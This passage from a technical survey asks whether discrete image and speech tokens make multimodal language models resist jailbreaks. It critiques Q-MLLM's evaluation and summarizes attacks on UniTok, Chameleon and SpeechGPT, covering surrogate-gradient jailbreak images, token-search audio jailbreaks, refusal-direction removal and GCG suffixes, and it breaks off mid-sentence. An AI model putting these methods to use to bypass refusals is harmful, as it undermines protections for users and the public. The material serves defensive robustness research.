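Two later defenses also made a classifier's internal computation coarser or less smooth. EMPIR combines the predictions of several networks, some of which run at low precision. K-winners-take-all keeps the $k$ largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the layer's output jumps whenever the set of winners changes. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past both of them and eleven other published defenses. These failures are more worrying than those of the older defenses because the defenders had already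 tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues had to tune each attack to its target.

Gupta and Ajanthan found in *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) that the gradients of low-precision networks can shrink to almost nothing, which makes the networks look more robust than they are. Rescaling a classifier's output scores can restore the gradients without changing its predicted labels. An attacker may therefore need to correct for vanishing gradients as well as the rounding step.

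Learned codebooks have had more success in helping classifiers recognize corrupted or stylized images. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021) adds codes from an image tokenizer to a classifier's usual continuous input, and reports better recognition of sketches and corrupted photographs. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) uses a tokenizer to generate altered training images, again mainly to improve recognition of corrupted or stylized images. These test images were not designed to exploit the codebook, so the gains are weak evidence that a codebook would withstand an adaptive attacker.

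### How Q-MLLM processes an image

Zhao and colleagues presented Q-MLLM at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. The main version follows the design of LLaVA-1.5. Its encoder computes 576 patch vectors and one global vector that summarizes the whole image. LLaVA-1.5 discards the global vector, but Q-MLLM keeps it and sends it through the projector with the patch vectors.

The global vector serves only as a toxicity filter. The system finds the closest of 128 stored vectors and checks whether that entry has a toxic label. To assign the labels, Zhao and colleagues ran a calibration set through the system, with 50 images from each of seven toxic categories and 500 neutral ones. If $P(c \mid k)$ is the share of the images landing on entry $k$ that belong to category $c$, the label is

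$$M(k) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } P(c \mid k) > 0.6 \text{ for some toxic category } c, \\ \text{neutral} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The categories are pornography, blood, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes, guns and knives. If the image maps to a toxic entry, the system refuses immediately and never passes the image to the language model.

For other images, the system rounds each of the 576 patch vectors to an entry in the 16,000-entry codebook and passes the results to the language model along with the text. The entries are learned from images and are not word embeddings, so Q-MLLM does not perform nearest-token projection.

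Training has two stages. In the first, the encoder and the language model stay frozen while the projector and both codebooks learn from about 558,000 captioned images. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}} + 0.5\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{global}}) + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{semantic}} .$$

The first term measures how well the model predicts the caption. The next two pull the codebook entries and the projector's outputs toward each other. The last pulls the rounded global vector toward the language model's representation of the caption, which should help the filter group images by meaning.

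In the second stage, the projector and codebooks stay fixed while the language model learns from 665,000 conversations about images. Neither stage uses data made specifically for safety training. The quantizer slows inference only slightly, with an average time of 1.18 seconds compared with 1.13 for LLaVA-1.5.

### The reported results

Zhao and colleagues tested Q-MLLM with two optimized attacks. ImgJP alters an image so that the model begins to comply with harmful requests, and they tested it on 520 requests. They tested VAA, an attack from Qi and colleagues, on 40 requests with no limit on the pixel changes. They also used the readable images from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, and asked the models to describe toxic pictures. The table gives defense success rates in percent. Q-MLLM-8B uses a Llama 3 language model, and Q-InstructBLIP applies the same method to InstructBLIP.

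| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | Q-MLLM-7B | LLaVA-Next-8B | Q-MLLM-8B | InstructBLIP | Q-InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, 8/255 | 58.5 | 100 | 65.7 | 100 | 60.2 | 100 |
| ImgJP, 16/255 | 54.4 | 100 | 55.6 | 100 | 53.7 | 100 |
| ImgJP, no limit | 26.2 | 100 | 53.8 | 100 | 33.2 | 100 |
| VAA, no limit | 50.0 | 97.5 | 65.0 | 97.5 | 55.0 | 97.5 |
| FigStep | 43.0 | 96.6 | 62.2 | 92.4 | 43.2 | 90.2 |
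| MM-SafetyBench | 64.8 | 96.5 | 61.6 | 90.4 | 66.4 | 87.8 |
| Toxic pictures | 1.0 | 75.9 | 1.3 | 74.3 | 0.6 | 62.8 |

Q-MLLM-7B's headline average of 98.4 percent covers the first six rows, so it counts ImgJP three times. Only one of the 40 VAA requests got a harmful answer. That request also succeeded with no image, and it failed after Zhao and colleagues edited the model's response to it. Qi and colleagues' original setup uses one image for all 40 requests, so the VAA result may depend on a single optimized image.

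Some defenses that keep the visual tokens continuous, without a codebook, also scored well against ImgJP, though not as well as Q-MLLM. CAT, which trains the language model against attacks on its continuous embeddings, had a defense success rate of 99.0 percent when the perturbation was limited to 8/255 and 83.1 percent when it was unlimited. The defense of Ding and colleagues, which checks answers after the model writes them, reached 94.6 percent against unlimited perturbations.

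On ordinary tasks, Q-MLLM-7B scored 66.2 percent on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, compared with 61.2 for LLaVA-1.5. It did worse on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, averaging 78.9 against LLaVA-1.5's 83.3. It also scored lower on MM-Vet, with 27.9 against 29.2.

Further fine-tuning on a better dataset raised Q-MLLM-7B's scores to 69.9 on ScienceQA and 29.8 on MM-Vet, and brought its POPE average to about 84. Zhao and colleagues don't report any attacks on this improved version, so they haven't shown that one model can achieve both these utility scores and the original version's high safety scores.

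### Whether the attack had a gradient

Zhao and colleagues attribute Q-MLLM's resistance to optimized images to the quantizer's stop-gradient operation, which they say blocks gradients and so prevents an attacker from optimizing pixels. If that were true, the failed attacks would be weak evidence that the model is robust.

Model code posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, suggests that the gradient was available. It comes from vincentchao, in *qllava-1.5 / qllava_final.py*, and appears to be the developers' own, since Zhao and colleagues' model card loads a version of Q-MLLM from the same account. For a vector $h$ with nearest codebook entry $e$, both quantizers in the code output

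$$z = h + \operatorname{sg}(e - h),$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ is the stop-gradient operation. It leaves its argument's value unchanged but treats that argument as a constant when the program computes slopes. The output is therefore exactly $e$, but the slope of $z$ with respect to $h$ is 1.

This is the straight-through estimator, and Lin and colleagues used the same formula. vincentchao labels one of these lines with that name in *qllava-next / qllava3_test.py*, code for a sister model. The stop-gradient removes the quantizer from the derivative and lets the gradient pass, the opposite of the effect Zhao and colleagues describe. Training also needs this gradient, because the caption loss can reach the projector only through the patch codebook.

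An ordinary gradient attack on this code uses straight-through gradients by default. Zhao and colleagues do not specify which gradient their attack used, but their loss curves also suggest that it was most likely straight-through. When they attacked Q-MLLM with steps of 1/255, the loss fell for about 250 steps before leveling off. With an exact gradient of zero, it would not have fallen at all. Only the attack script could confirm which gradient they used.

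That makes the evaluation better than their own explanation suggests. The attacker had a reasonable surrogate, and the attack still failed on every request.

The code also appears to contain a programming error. An image's visual tokens form a table with 576 rows, one for each patch, and 4,096 columns of features. Both files transpose this table before cutting it into 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers, so each vector holds about seven features from every patch instead of all the features of one patch. If the tested model worked this way, its codebook did not round patches as the published method describes, and a change to one patch could affect every lookup. Its robustness might not carry over to a corrected version, so anyone re-testing it would have to establish which version they were attacking.

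### Reading the loss curves

Zhao and colleagues plotted the loss over 2,000 iterations for one harmful request, with no limit on the pixel changes. On LLaVA-1.5, the loss fell below 50 after 500 iterations. On Q-MLLM with steps of 1/255, it stopped falling after about 250. With steps of 4/255, the changes were larger and the loss leveled off after about 500 iterations. With steps of 0.5/255, the loss hardly fell and stayed substantially higher.

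They explain the last result by saying that such small steps cannot push a vector into another cell. But steps can add up, as in the two-entry example, where three steps together crossed a boundary that no single step could. At 0.5/255 per step, 2,000 iterations can move a pixel by 1,000/255, almost four times its range. Small steps would fail for the stated reason only if something canceled them along the way, such as rounding the image to whole grey levels after each step.

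A better explanation is that the surrogate gradient pointed in poor directions, as it can with a coarse codebook. An optimizer can then keep moving within a region without finding the code changes that would help the attack.

The results for the three step sizes also show that at least one search was inadequate. With no limit on the pixels, every run could have reached the same images, but the run with steps of 0.5/255 ended at a higher loss than the others. That run therefore missed better images, and the other runs may have too.

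Zhao and colleagues' threat model gives the attacker all the weights, but their attacks were barely adaptive. They used ImgJP and VAA, which other researchers developed for models without a codebook, and the only adjustment they describe is the change in step size. An attacker could also use a weighted average of nearby codebook entries as the surrogate, restart from many images, or train a smooth substitute for the quantizer. Athalye and colleagues recommend combining attacks for each input and counting a request as defended only if every attack on it fails.

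Transferred images exposed the weakness of the attack on thermometer encoding, and they would be an easy check for Q-MLLM too. Q-MLLM-7B keeps its vision encoder frozen and otherwise resembles LLaVA-1.5, so an attacker could optimize images on LLaVA-1.5 and submit them to Q-MLLM. Zhao and colleagues report no such test.

The Q-MLLM paper also acknowledges that it did not test gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack, which try random changes and keep the ones that help. It predicts that these attacks would be much harder on a large language model, partly because the attacker has only 16,000 patch vectors to work with. This understates the attacker's options, since the attacker can influence which of those vectors is chosen at each of 576 positions. But random search on a language model takes a lot of computation, and the paper may be right that it would do poorly.

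### What else could explain the refusals

Even if the attacks were strong enough, the codebook might not be the reason they failed. Q-MLLM differs from LLaVA-1.5 in several ways, and Zhao and colleagues did not test a version with the same language model and training but without the patch codebook. Their ablations, which vary one component at a time, cover only the filter's threshold and calibration images.

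Q-MLLM-7B may use a different language model from LLaVA-1.5. Zhao and colleagues say it uses Llama2-7B, but they cite Vicuna, the model inside LLaVA-1.5. If they used the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta trained extensively to refuse harmful requests, some of the improvement over LLaVA-1.5 would come from the language model.

The utility scores hint at such a difference. Rounding removes information from the image, so the codebook is unlikely to have raised the ScienceQA score by 5 points. A stronger language model could easily have done so.

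Without images, Q-MLLM-7B's defense success rate was 97.5 percent on the VAA requests and 100 percent on those from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. Ding and colleagues found that visual fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals even when the model gets no image, and Q-MLLM went through such fine-tuning without any safety data. Its near-perfect refusal rate afterwards suggests that the language model already had strong refusals before the fine-tuning. Those refusals would make image attacks harder with or without a codebook.

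A different language model probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The best evidence is Q-InstructBLIP, which had a defense success rate of 100 percent against ImgJP with no limit, compared with 33.2 percent for InstructBLIP. Zhao and colleagues mention no change of language model there. The filter and the additional training remain possible causes in this case too.

The filter runs on every image, including those in the jailbreak tests. MM-SafetyBench contains generated scenes of harmful activities, and some may show weapons or other things the filter rejects. Every rejection counts as a successful defense, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how many there were. FigStep's pictures of plain text should trigger the filter less often.

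The filter probably did not affect the optimization shown in the loss curves. In the code vincentchao posted, an image that maps to a toxic entry raises an error and stops the run, but the plotted attacks ran for all 2,000 iterations. Either those images never mapped to a toxic entry or the filter was off. The filter could still have rejected finished images in the main tests.

The filter accounts for most of the defense against toxic pictures. It recognized 92.3 percent of the pornographic images, which is also the defense success rate for that category. The pictures were unaltered, so the 75.9 percent average measures how well the filter classifies ordinary images. An attacker with the model's weights could try to push a picture's global vector from a toxic entry to a neutral one, which would amount to attacking an image classifier with 128 cells. Zhao and colleagues did not test this attack.

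The marking also makes these scores hard to interpret. GPT-4o received only the model's answer, not the question or image, and marked it as unsafe if it mentioned any subject on a forbidden list. The list includes hate speech and crime, but also alcohol, smoking and visible knives. An answer could therefore pass by wrongly leaving out a wine glass but fail if it described the glass accurately, which helps explain why LLaVA-1.5 scored only 1.0 percent.

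In the jailbreak tests, this scoring method can't distinguish a refusal from an answer that misses the point. Zhao and colleagues say that for FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, rounding degrades the harmful content until it no longer triggers unsafe answers. If so, the model would be failing to understand the content rather than regaining its ability to refuse.

On the part of MM-Vet that requires reading text in images, Q-MLLM-7B scored 19.4 and LLaVA-1.5 scored 21.2. This small loss can hardly explain why the defense success rate against FigStep's typographic requests rose from 43.0 to 96.6 percent. If Q-MLLM can still read the text about as well as LLaVA-1.5, the better explanation is that it refuses more often, whether because of its language model, its training or the codebook.

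### An image with no limits

Q-MLLM scored perfectly against ImgJP with unlimited pixel changes. That would be a warning sign in a classifier, but a language model can pass this test without gradient masking, especially if it refuses almost everything in text and the request is openly harmful. Even LLaVA-Next-8B, which has no codebook, kept a defense success rate of 53.8 percent in this test.

It would therefore be unfair to treat the result as proof of a weak attack, although a weak attack would produce the same score.

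A harmless goal would help separate these possibilities. For example, an evaluator could start from a photograph of a dog, ask Q-MLLM which animal it shows, and optimize the pixels until the answer is "cat". With no limit on the changes, a solution exists as long as the model can recognize a photograph of a cat. If the attack couldn't find any image that produced this answer, its failure on harmful requests would mean little. If it succeeded easily, the refusals would be much more convincing, though harmful requests could still be harder to optimize.

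Nobody appears to have published an independent re-test of Q-MLLM. Zhao and colleagues' model card lists a second version built on UniTok, an existing image tokenizer, with defense success rates of 98.4 percent against jailbreaks and 78.4 percent on toxic images. Until someone tests either version with attacks designed for it, the best evidence of how well such codebooks resist attack comes from attacks on other models that use them.

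## Attacks on models that already use discrete image or speech tokens

Zhao and colleagues added a codebook to a model designed without one. Other models have a codebook built in, and the components after it are trained to work from its codes. Several groups have attacked these models with methods that take the codebook into account. These attacks are the closest available test of whether rounding inputs to codes makes images as hard to attack as text.

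The test is limited because the developers chose these codebooks to preserve pictures and speech well, not to stop attackers. A coarser codebook might resist attacks better.

### Image tokenizers under attack

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked three image tokenizers. TiTok turns an image into 128 tokens, each from a codebook of 8,192 entries, so the tokens carry at most 1,664 bits per image, about a fifth of the limit for Q-MLLM. UniTok describes each position with eight codes, each from its own codebook of 4,096 entries, and was trained on 1.28 billion captioned images. FlexTok can vary the number of tokens per image.

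They also attacked two larger models that contain these tokenizers. FuseLIP uses TiTok to compare images with text, which lets it classify images and find ones that match a query. UniTok-MLLM uses a Llama 2 language model to answer questions about images.

Their first attack works on the tokenizer alone. If $h_i(x)$ is the encoder's vector for token $i$ before rounding, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ within the budget $\epsilon$ that moves these vectors as far as possible:

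$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_i \lVert h_i(x + \delta) - h_i(x) \rVert^2 .$$

This attack requires no labels and no access to the language model or the codebook. The quantizer comes after $h_i$, so its zero gradient does not block the attack.

Their second attack is end-to-end. It uses the whole system's final output and passes gradients through the quantizer with a straight-through estimator. For classification, they used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

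The end-to-end attacks sharply reduced the models' accuracy at a budget of 2/255, less than 1 percent of the pixel range. UniTok's average accuracy on three classification datasets fell from 84.1 to 0.0 percent. FuseLIP's average over two classification and two retrieval tasks fell from 77.3 to 4.0 percent, and UniTok-MLLM's average on three image question sets fell from 66.9 to 10.0 percent. The undefended CIFAR-10 classifier of Chen and colleagues did about as badly at the same budget.

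The attack on the tokenizer alone was sometimes much weaker than the end-to-end attack. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognized classes, it left the larger FuseLIP model with 70.5 percent accuracy at 2/255, while the end-to-end attack left 2.6 percent. A defender who tried only the tokenizer attack would have reported a fairly robust model. The two attacks were closer in strength against UniTok. The tokenizer attack reduced accuracy on ImageNet to zero, though it left an average of about 39 percent on the question-answering sets.

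### Changed tokens and changed answers

The guarantee for rounding requires every vector to stay in its cell, and these tokenizers fell far short of this. In two sizes of TiTok, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that their tokenizer attack, when it succeeded at 4/255, changed about 127 of the 128 tokens.

Unsuccessful attacks changed almost as many tokens, between 125 and 126. At 2/255, unsuccessful attacks changed an average of 77 tokens in the smaller model and 118 in the larger. FuseLIP still gave the right answer even when nearly every code was different, probably because many of the new codes meant much the same as the old ones. A tokenizer has to reconstruct the picture from its codes, so entries that lie close together tend to stand for similar content.

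Loughzali and colleagues tested this more directly on medical images. They compared two attacks on the tokenizer that push each vector toward the nearest quantization boundary. One stops as soon as the token changes, and the other continues past the boundary. They ran both attacks, along with random perturbations of the same size, on LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model. Its encoder was MedITok, a version of UniTok trained on medical images. The table covers 99 simple questions that the model had answered correctly before the attack, such as which part of the body an image shows.

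| Budget | Attack | Tokens changed (%) | Average distance moved | Answers still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | stops at the boundary | 99.5 | 24.9 | 96 |
| 2/255 | continues past it | 98.7 | 50.6 | 59 |
| 2/255 | random | 28.3 | – | 99 |
| 8/255 | stops at the boundary | 100.0 | 38.6 | 98 |
| 8/255 | continues past it | 100.0 | 71.3 | 1 |
| 8/255 | random | 74.6 | – | 98 |

(Loughzali and colleagues scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so these budgets are half as large when expressed as a fraction of the pixel range.)

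Two attacks changed every token, but one left 98 percent of the answers correct and the other left 1 percent. The attacks may have moved the encoder's vectors in different directions as well as by different distances, so the experiment doesn't prove that distance alone causes the errors. But it does show that the language model uses the codes as approximations of those vectors, not as arbitrary symbols. An attacker who moves the vectors far enough gets the same result as in a continuous model, with a small rounding error added, because a codebook that preserves meaning well also preserves an adversarial change in meaning.

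On diagnostic questions, the stronger attack made LLaVA-Med report disease in all seven healthy retinas that it had previously judged correctly. It also made the model label as benign all six malignant skin lesions that it had previously recognized. The attacker had no access to the question, the answer or gradients from the language model. The samples were very small, with only 20 images from each of three datasets.

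In the same study, LlamaGen's tokenizer, which uses a single learned codebook, looked robust to one attack but was vulnerable to a different one. Loughzali and colleagues measured performance with the AUC, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. When a classifier read the rounded vectors directly, the attack that continues past the boundary lowered the AUC only from 0.863 to 0.836 for LlamaGen, but from 0.919 to 0.239 for MedITok.

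They then attacked a different setup, where a decoder turns the codes back into an image and a classifier labels that image. The attacker knew the correct label and followed the gradient through the tokenizer, decoder and classifier. This reduced the AUC from 0.945 to 0.005 for LlamaGen's tokenizer, and to 0.013 or less for all four tokenizers in the study. Attacking the classifier directly, without a tokenizer, reduced the AUC to zero, so the rounding had added almost no protection.

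These images did much less harm to classifiers that read the rounded vectors directly, whose AUC stayed between 0.74 and 0.78. But the attacker had optimized the images for the other arrangement. Loughzali and colleagues don't report an attack that used labels against the direct classifiers, so those classifiers may be weaker than they look.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a similar difference between two attacks on UniTok. When they moved an image's vectors toward those of a chosen target image, the decoded picture took on the target's appearance. When they instead optimized end-to-end for a wrong label, they fooled the classifier, but the decoded picture still looked like the original. A defender therefore can't rely on decoding the tokens and looking at the result to catch an attack.

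### Training the encoder to hold still

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tried to repair the tokenizers with adversarial training. They fine-tuned only the encoder, and left the codebook and everything after it unchanged. For each training image, they ran their tokenizer attack on the encoder being trained, then adjusted the encoder's parameters $\theta$ so that its output for the attacked image stayed close to what the original encoder had produced for the clean one:

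$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_i \lVert h_i^{\theta}(x + \delta) - h_i^{\text{orig}}(x) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $D$ is the set of training images, which need no labels. The training radius is the budget used in training, and it sets how large an attack the encoder learns to withstand. The table gives average accuracies in percent. In each group of three numbers, the first is for clean images, and the second and third are for end-to-end attacks at 2/255 and 4/255.

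| Training radius | UniTok, classification | FuseLIP, classification and retrieval | UniTok-MLLM, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 77.3 / 4.0 / 0.6 | 66.9 / 10.0 / 6.4 |
| 4/255 | 82.4 / 60.3 / 36.0 | 74.6 / 52.1 / 27.0 | 62.5 / 45.2 / 35.2 |
| 8/255 | 77.8 / 65.1 / 50.1 | 72.2 / 55.2 / 38.3 | 59.1 / 47.1 / 39.4 |
| 12/255 | 72.8 / 61.8 / 51.5 | 68.1 / 55.3 / 40.0 | 57.5 / 47.0 / 40.0 |
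| 16/255 | 66.7 / 58.7 / 49.3 | 63.5 / 52.6 / 40.6 | 54.6 / 45.6 / 38.6 |

With a training radius of 8/255, UniTok-MLLM lost 7.8 points of accuracy on clean images and gained 37.1 points under attack at 2/255. Larger training radii reduced clean accuracy further and added little accuracy under attack. The gain in robustness is real, since the attacks in the table differ from the one used in training and the attackers had access to the whole system.

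The encoder-only method was also faster, taking 1.17 seconds per image for a training step on the smaller FuseLIP model, compared with 2.56 seconds for adversarial training of the full model. Training a tokenizer and a classifier together for one task gave better results on that task, with 79.4 percent accuracy on Imagenette at 2/255, against 64.4 percent for the encoder-only method. But when Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved that tokenizer into FuseLIP, the model's accuracy on the two retrieval tasks was only 31.8 and 15.2 percent without any attack.

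The codebook may have helped the training. Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that the encoder doesn't have to return exactly the same vector for an attacked image as for the clean one, because any vector in the same cell yields the same code. Their token counts seem to support this, since the tokenizer attack at 4/255 changed no tokens on average after training at a radius of 8/255 or more.

Those counts overstate robustness, however. FuseLIP's average accuracy at that radius still fell from 72.2 to 55.2 percent under the end-to-end attack at 2/255. Everything after the quantizer receives only codes, so each successful attack must have changed at least one token, which the tokenizer attack had failed to do on these images. UniTok shows the same gap. With a radius of 8/255, its ImageNet accuracy was 61.7 percent under the tokenizer attack at 2/255, slightly above the 58.3 percent reported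 for clean images, but only 40.3 percent under the end-to-end attack.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues don't compare their encoder with a continuous one given the same training, so their results don't show how much the codebook contributes. Continuous encoders also benefit from adversarial training. Malik and Naseer (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, put adversarially trained encoders into vision-language models and found that these encoders substantially reduced toxic output under white-box jailbreaks at every attack strength tested. In their experiments, robustness carried over to the full model best when the encoder had large-scale adversarial pretraining on images and text together.

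The jailbreaks matter because Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured accuracy, not refusals. They also showed examples of captions that an attacker had chosen in advance. Under attack at 4/255, the original UniTok-MLLM described a target image instead of the real one, or produced an insult or a fraudulent request word for word. With the fine-tuned tokenizer, it described the real image. These examples show that an attacker can control a codebook model's output quite precisely, but they don't give a success rate or test whether an attack can make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

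A jailbreaker can also use larger perturbations than any used in training. At a budget of 16/255, even the weaker tokenizer attack reduced the ImageNet accuracy of the UniTok encoder trained at 8/255 to 3.8 percent. On Imagenette, the same encoder's accuracy fell from 97.4 percent at 2/255 to 29.8 percent at 16/255.

Loughzali and colleagues had much less success with a version of this defense. Their fine-tuned encoders resisted the type of attack used in training, but the AUC for the tokenizers with learned codebooks fell to about zero under two other attacks. They trained on only 128 images, with attacks computed in advance, so their result is weak evidence about the encoders of Bhagwatkar and colleagues. But it shows that testing an encoder only with the attack it was trained on can miss weaknesses to other attacks.

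They also tried adding noise just before the quantizer and taking a majority vote over repeated runs. This preserved most of the AUC against the two boundary attacks but none of it against the attack that used labels. The voting does provide a certificate of stability, but a system that always gives the same answer is also perfectly stable. For one tokenizer, the voting certified at least 98 percent of the images in two datasets while the accuracy was exactly 50 percent.

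### Jailbreaking Chameleon

The main evidence on refusals comes from an older paper, *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024). It attacks Meta's Chameleon, whose tokenizer turns an image into 1,024 discrete tokens. The researchers had the model's weights and placed no limit on how the image could look. Without an attack, Chameleon-7B gave harmful answers to 2.5 percent of their 80 test requests.

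To get a gradient, they trained a small differentiable network to stand in for the quantizer. They built two versions. The embedding version takes each vector from the image encoder and predicts the embedding that the language model would normally receive for the corresponding token. The one-hot version predicts a probability for each possible token, and the language model receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities.

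They optimized a separate image for each request with the stand-in in place, and then tested the finished images again with the real tokenizer:

| Stand-in | Success with the stand-in | Success with the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding version | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| One-hot version | 71.3% | 47.5% |

This is the best evidence for discretization from any of these models. Restoring the quantizer cut the embedding version's success rate from 70 percent to zero, with the same images and the same language model. That attack had presumably relied on vectors that don't correspond to any token, and rounding removed them. The one-hot version stayed closer to real tokens and kept two thirds of its success rate.

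The 47.5 percent is a lower bound on what an attacker could have achieved. Rando and colleagues ran the forward pass through the stand-in while optimizing, although Athalye and colleagues had found in 2018 that this can make an attack much weaker. The later attacks on UniTok and TiTok ran the forward pass through the real quantizer and used a stand-in only for the gradient.

The result also depended heavily on how much the researchers softened the one-hot network's predictions. Without softening, the network usually assigned so much probability to the right token that the gradient toward every other token vanished, and the attack succeeded on 12.9 percent of requests with the stand-in and on none with the real tokenizer. With too much softening, the attack again failed completely on the real tokenizer. An evaluator who had tried only one of those settings could have concluded that Chameleon's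 tokenizer was a perfect defense.

Rando and colleagues report that their image attack succeeded more often than GCG, a leading text attack that searches over tokens, which succeeded on 63.8 percent of the requests. They estimate that the image attack also needed about a third of the computation, even though it controlled 1,024 tokens and GCG controlled 20. Both comparisons use images tested with the stand-in, which no deployed model contains. With the real tokenizer, the image attack succeeded on 47.5 percent of the requests, fewer than GCG.

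In 2024, Chameleon's tokenizer made images harder to exploit than text, at least for this attack. Under the capacity explanation, images should have been easier to exploit because they supplied many more tokens. An attacker working through pixels can't choose those tokens freely, though, and this search may have used them poorly. The 47.5 percent success rate was still 19 times the rate without an attack, and matching the robustness of text was a small achievement because text attacks worked on most requests.

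The images did not work on other models. On Chameleon-30B, a larger model of the same family, universal images optimized on the 7B model succeeded on 0.0 percent of requests, and the refusal rate stayed at 98.8 percent. Text attacks transferred slightly better, succeeding on up to 6.3 percent of requests. The one-hot images are the fairer test of transfer, because images from the embedding version had already failed on Chameleon-7B once the real tokenizer was restored. Images optimized on adapter models often fail to transfer too, so the codebook may not be the reason these images failed.

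An attacker who needs the target model's weights to craft a jailbreak image can edit those weights instead. When Rando and colleagues suppressed the internal direction associated with refusal, Chameleon-7B gave harmful answers to 81.3 percent of requests, a higher rate than any of their images achieved. Jailbreak images are therefore mainly a threat when a model's weights are public but someone other than the attacker runs it.

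Tokenizing images lets a defender check how probable each image's token sequence is and reject the unlikely ones. Some defenses against text attacks do this, because optimized text often looks like gibberish. The check would not have worked here, because the model assigned slightly higher probability to the tokens of the jailbreak images than to those of ordinary pictures.

Circuit Breakers, a defense that changes the model's internal representations of harmful content, worked much better. Its training used only text. When Rando and colleagues optimized new images against the protected model using the stand-in, they succeeded on 0.0 percent of requests with the one-hot version and 3.8 percent with the embedding version. Text attacks succeeded on 10.0 percent. The defense also often made the model produce gibberish, which the researchers had to exclude from their count of successes.

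This result gives only weak support to the idea that safety training on text can cover images when both arrive as tokens, because Circuit Breakers also stopped most of the embedding attacks, which fed the model vectors that were not tokens. The rounding therefore does not seem to explain why the defense carried over from text to images.

### Speech tokens

Speech models offer a second test. A speech tokenizer works like an image tokenizer, with short stretches of sound in place of patches.

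In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) attacked the vectors before quantization, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did. They optimized the sound against several speech encoders at once so that the attack would work on systems they had no access to. They also kept most of the change where louder parts of the speech would mask it.

The attack changed 99.88 percent of the tokens produced by S3Tokenizer, a discrete speech tokenizer, compared with 56.12 percent for random noise. S3Tokenizer was one of the encoders they had optimized against, so this figure does not show transfer. In a separate test with the speech model HuBERT, the attack raised the word error rate to 192.84 percent, while random noise of equal energy produced an error rate of only 9.83 percent. (The rate can exceed 100 percent because it counts inserted words.)

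Zhang and colleagues report that the attack also degraded transcription and audio understanding in commercial systems they could only query. Transfer seems to have been easier here than for the Chameleon images, probably because many different distortions can garble a sentence, while a jailbreak has to steer the model toward one kind of answer. They did not test refusals.

Two other groups attacked SpeechGPT, an open model that handles speech and text as tokens in one sequence. In *AdvWave*, Kang, Xu and Li (2024) got around the quantizer in two steps. They first searched for a sequence of speech tokens that would make the model comply, without considering sound. They then adjusted a recording until the tokenizer turned it into that sequence.

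The second step doesn't need a gradient through the quantizer, because the attacker knows which codebook entry each vector should reach. The distance from a vector to that entry changes smoothly with the sound, so gradient descent can reduce it. The method works only if some recording produces the chosen tokens or comes close enough.

A judge model classified 60.3 percent of the attacks on SpeechGPT as successful across 520 harmful requests. Unmodified recordings of the requests succeeded 5.3 percent of the time, and the best text attack, read aloud by a synthetic voice, succeeded 17.0 percent of the time. The same study's attacks succeeded 88.4 percent of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 75.1 percent on Llama-Omni. Kang and colleagues think SpeechGPT's lower figure is more likely due to its extensive instruction tuning than to its discrete tokens, but the three models differ in too many ways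 to tell.

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, attacked SpeechGPT without using gradients. Their attacker knows the model's tokenizer and can see a score for how close the model is to giving the desired answer. The attack adds speech tokens to a spoken request, tries replacements for them one position at a time, and keeps whichever replacement improves the score most. It then synthesizes a recording and adjusts it until the tokenizer returns the chosen sequence.

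By their count, this succeeded in 89 percent of cases on average, compared with 23 percent when they simply spoke the harmful question. The test covered only 60 questions, ten in each of six categories, and relied mainly on human judgment, so the figure isn't comparable with the 60.3 percent from Kang and colleagues. SpeechGPT was also easy to attack, since a spoken request set in a fictional scenario succeeded 75 percent of the time without any optimization.

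Even so, the experiment removes the advantage that images and sound have under the search explanation. Ma and colleagues had no gradient to follow, and their attack succeeded with only a finite list of tokens and a score. When they dropped the spoken question and searched over the entire token sequence, the resulting noise still succeeded in 83 percent of cases.

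## Text-only models as a test of fully discrete input

Ma and colleagues jailbroke SpeechGPT with only a list of tokens and a score for each attempt, and an attacker can often get both from a text-only model too. A text-only model's input is already a sequence of vocabulary tokens, the form that nearest-token projection tries to give images. If discrete input alone made a model robust, text-only models would withstand adaptive attackers.

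In mid-2023, it still looked as if text-only models might resist adaptive attackers. The text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tried on Vicuna mostly failed, which left open whether harmful token sequences were rare or just hard to find. Soon afterwards, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that Vicuna's were just hard to find. It found them with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the text attack that Rando and colleagues later used on Chameleon.

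### How an attacker searches a discrete space

GCG appends 20 tokens to a harmful request and keeps changing them to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes, far too many to try. But everything after the embedding lookup is differentiable, so the attacker can estimate which swaps are worth testing. If $e_{\text{old}}$ is the embedding at some position and $e_{\text{new}}$ is a candidate replacement, the swap changes the loss $L$ by roughly

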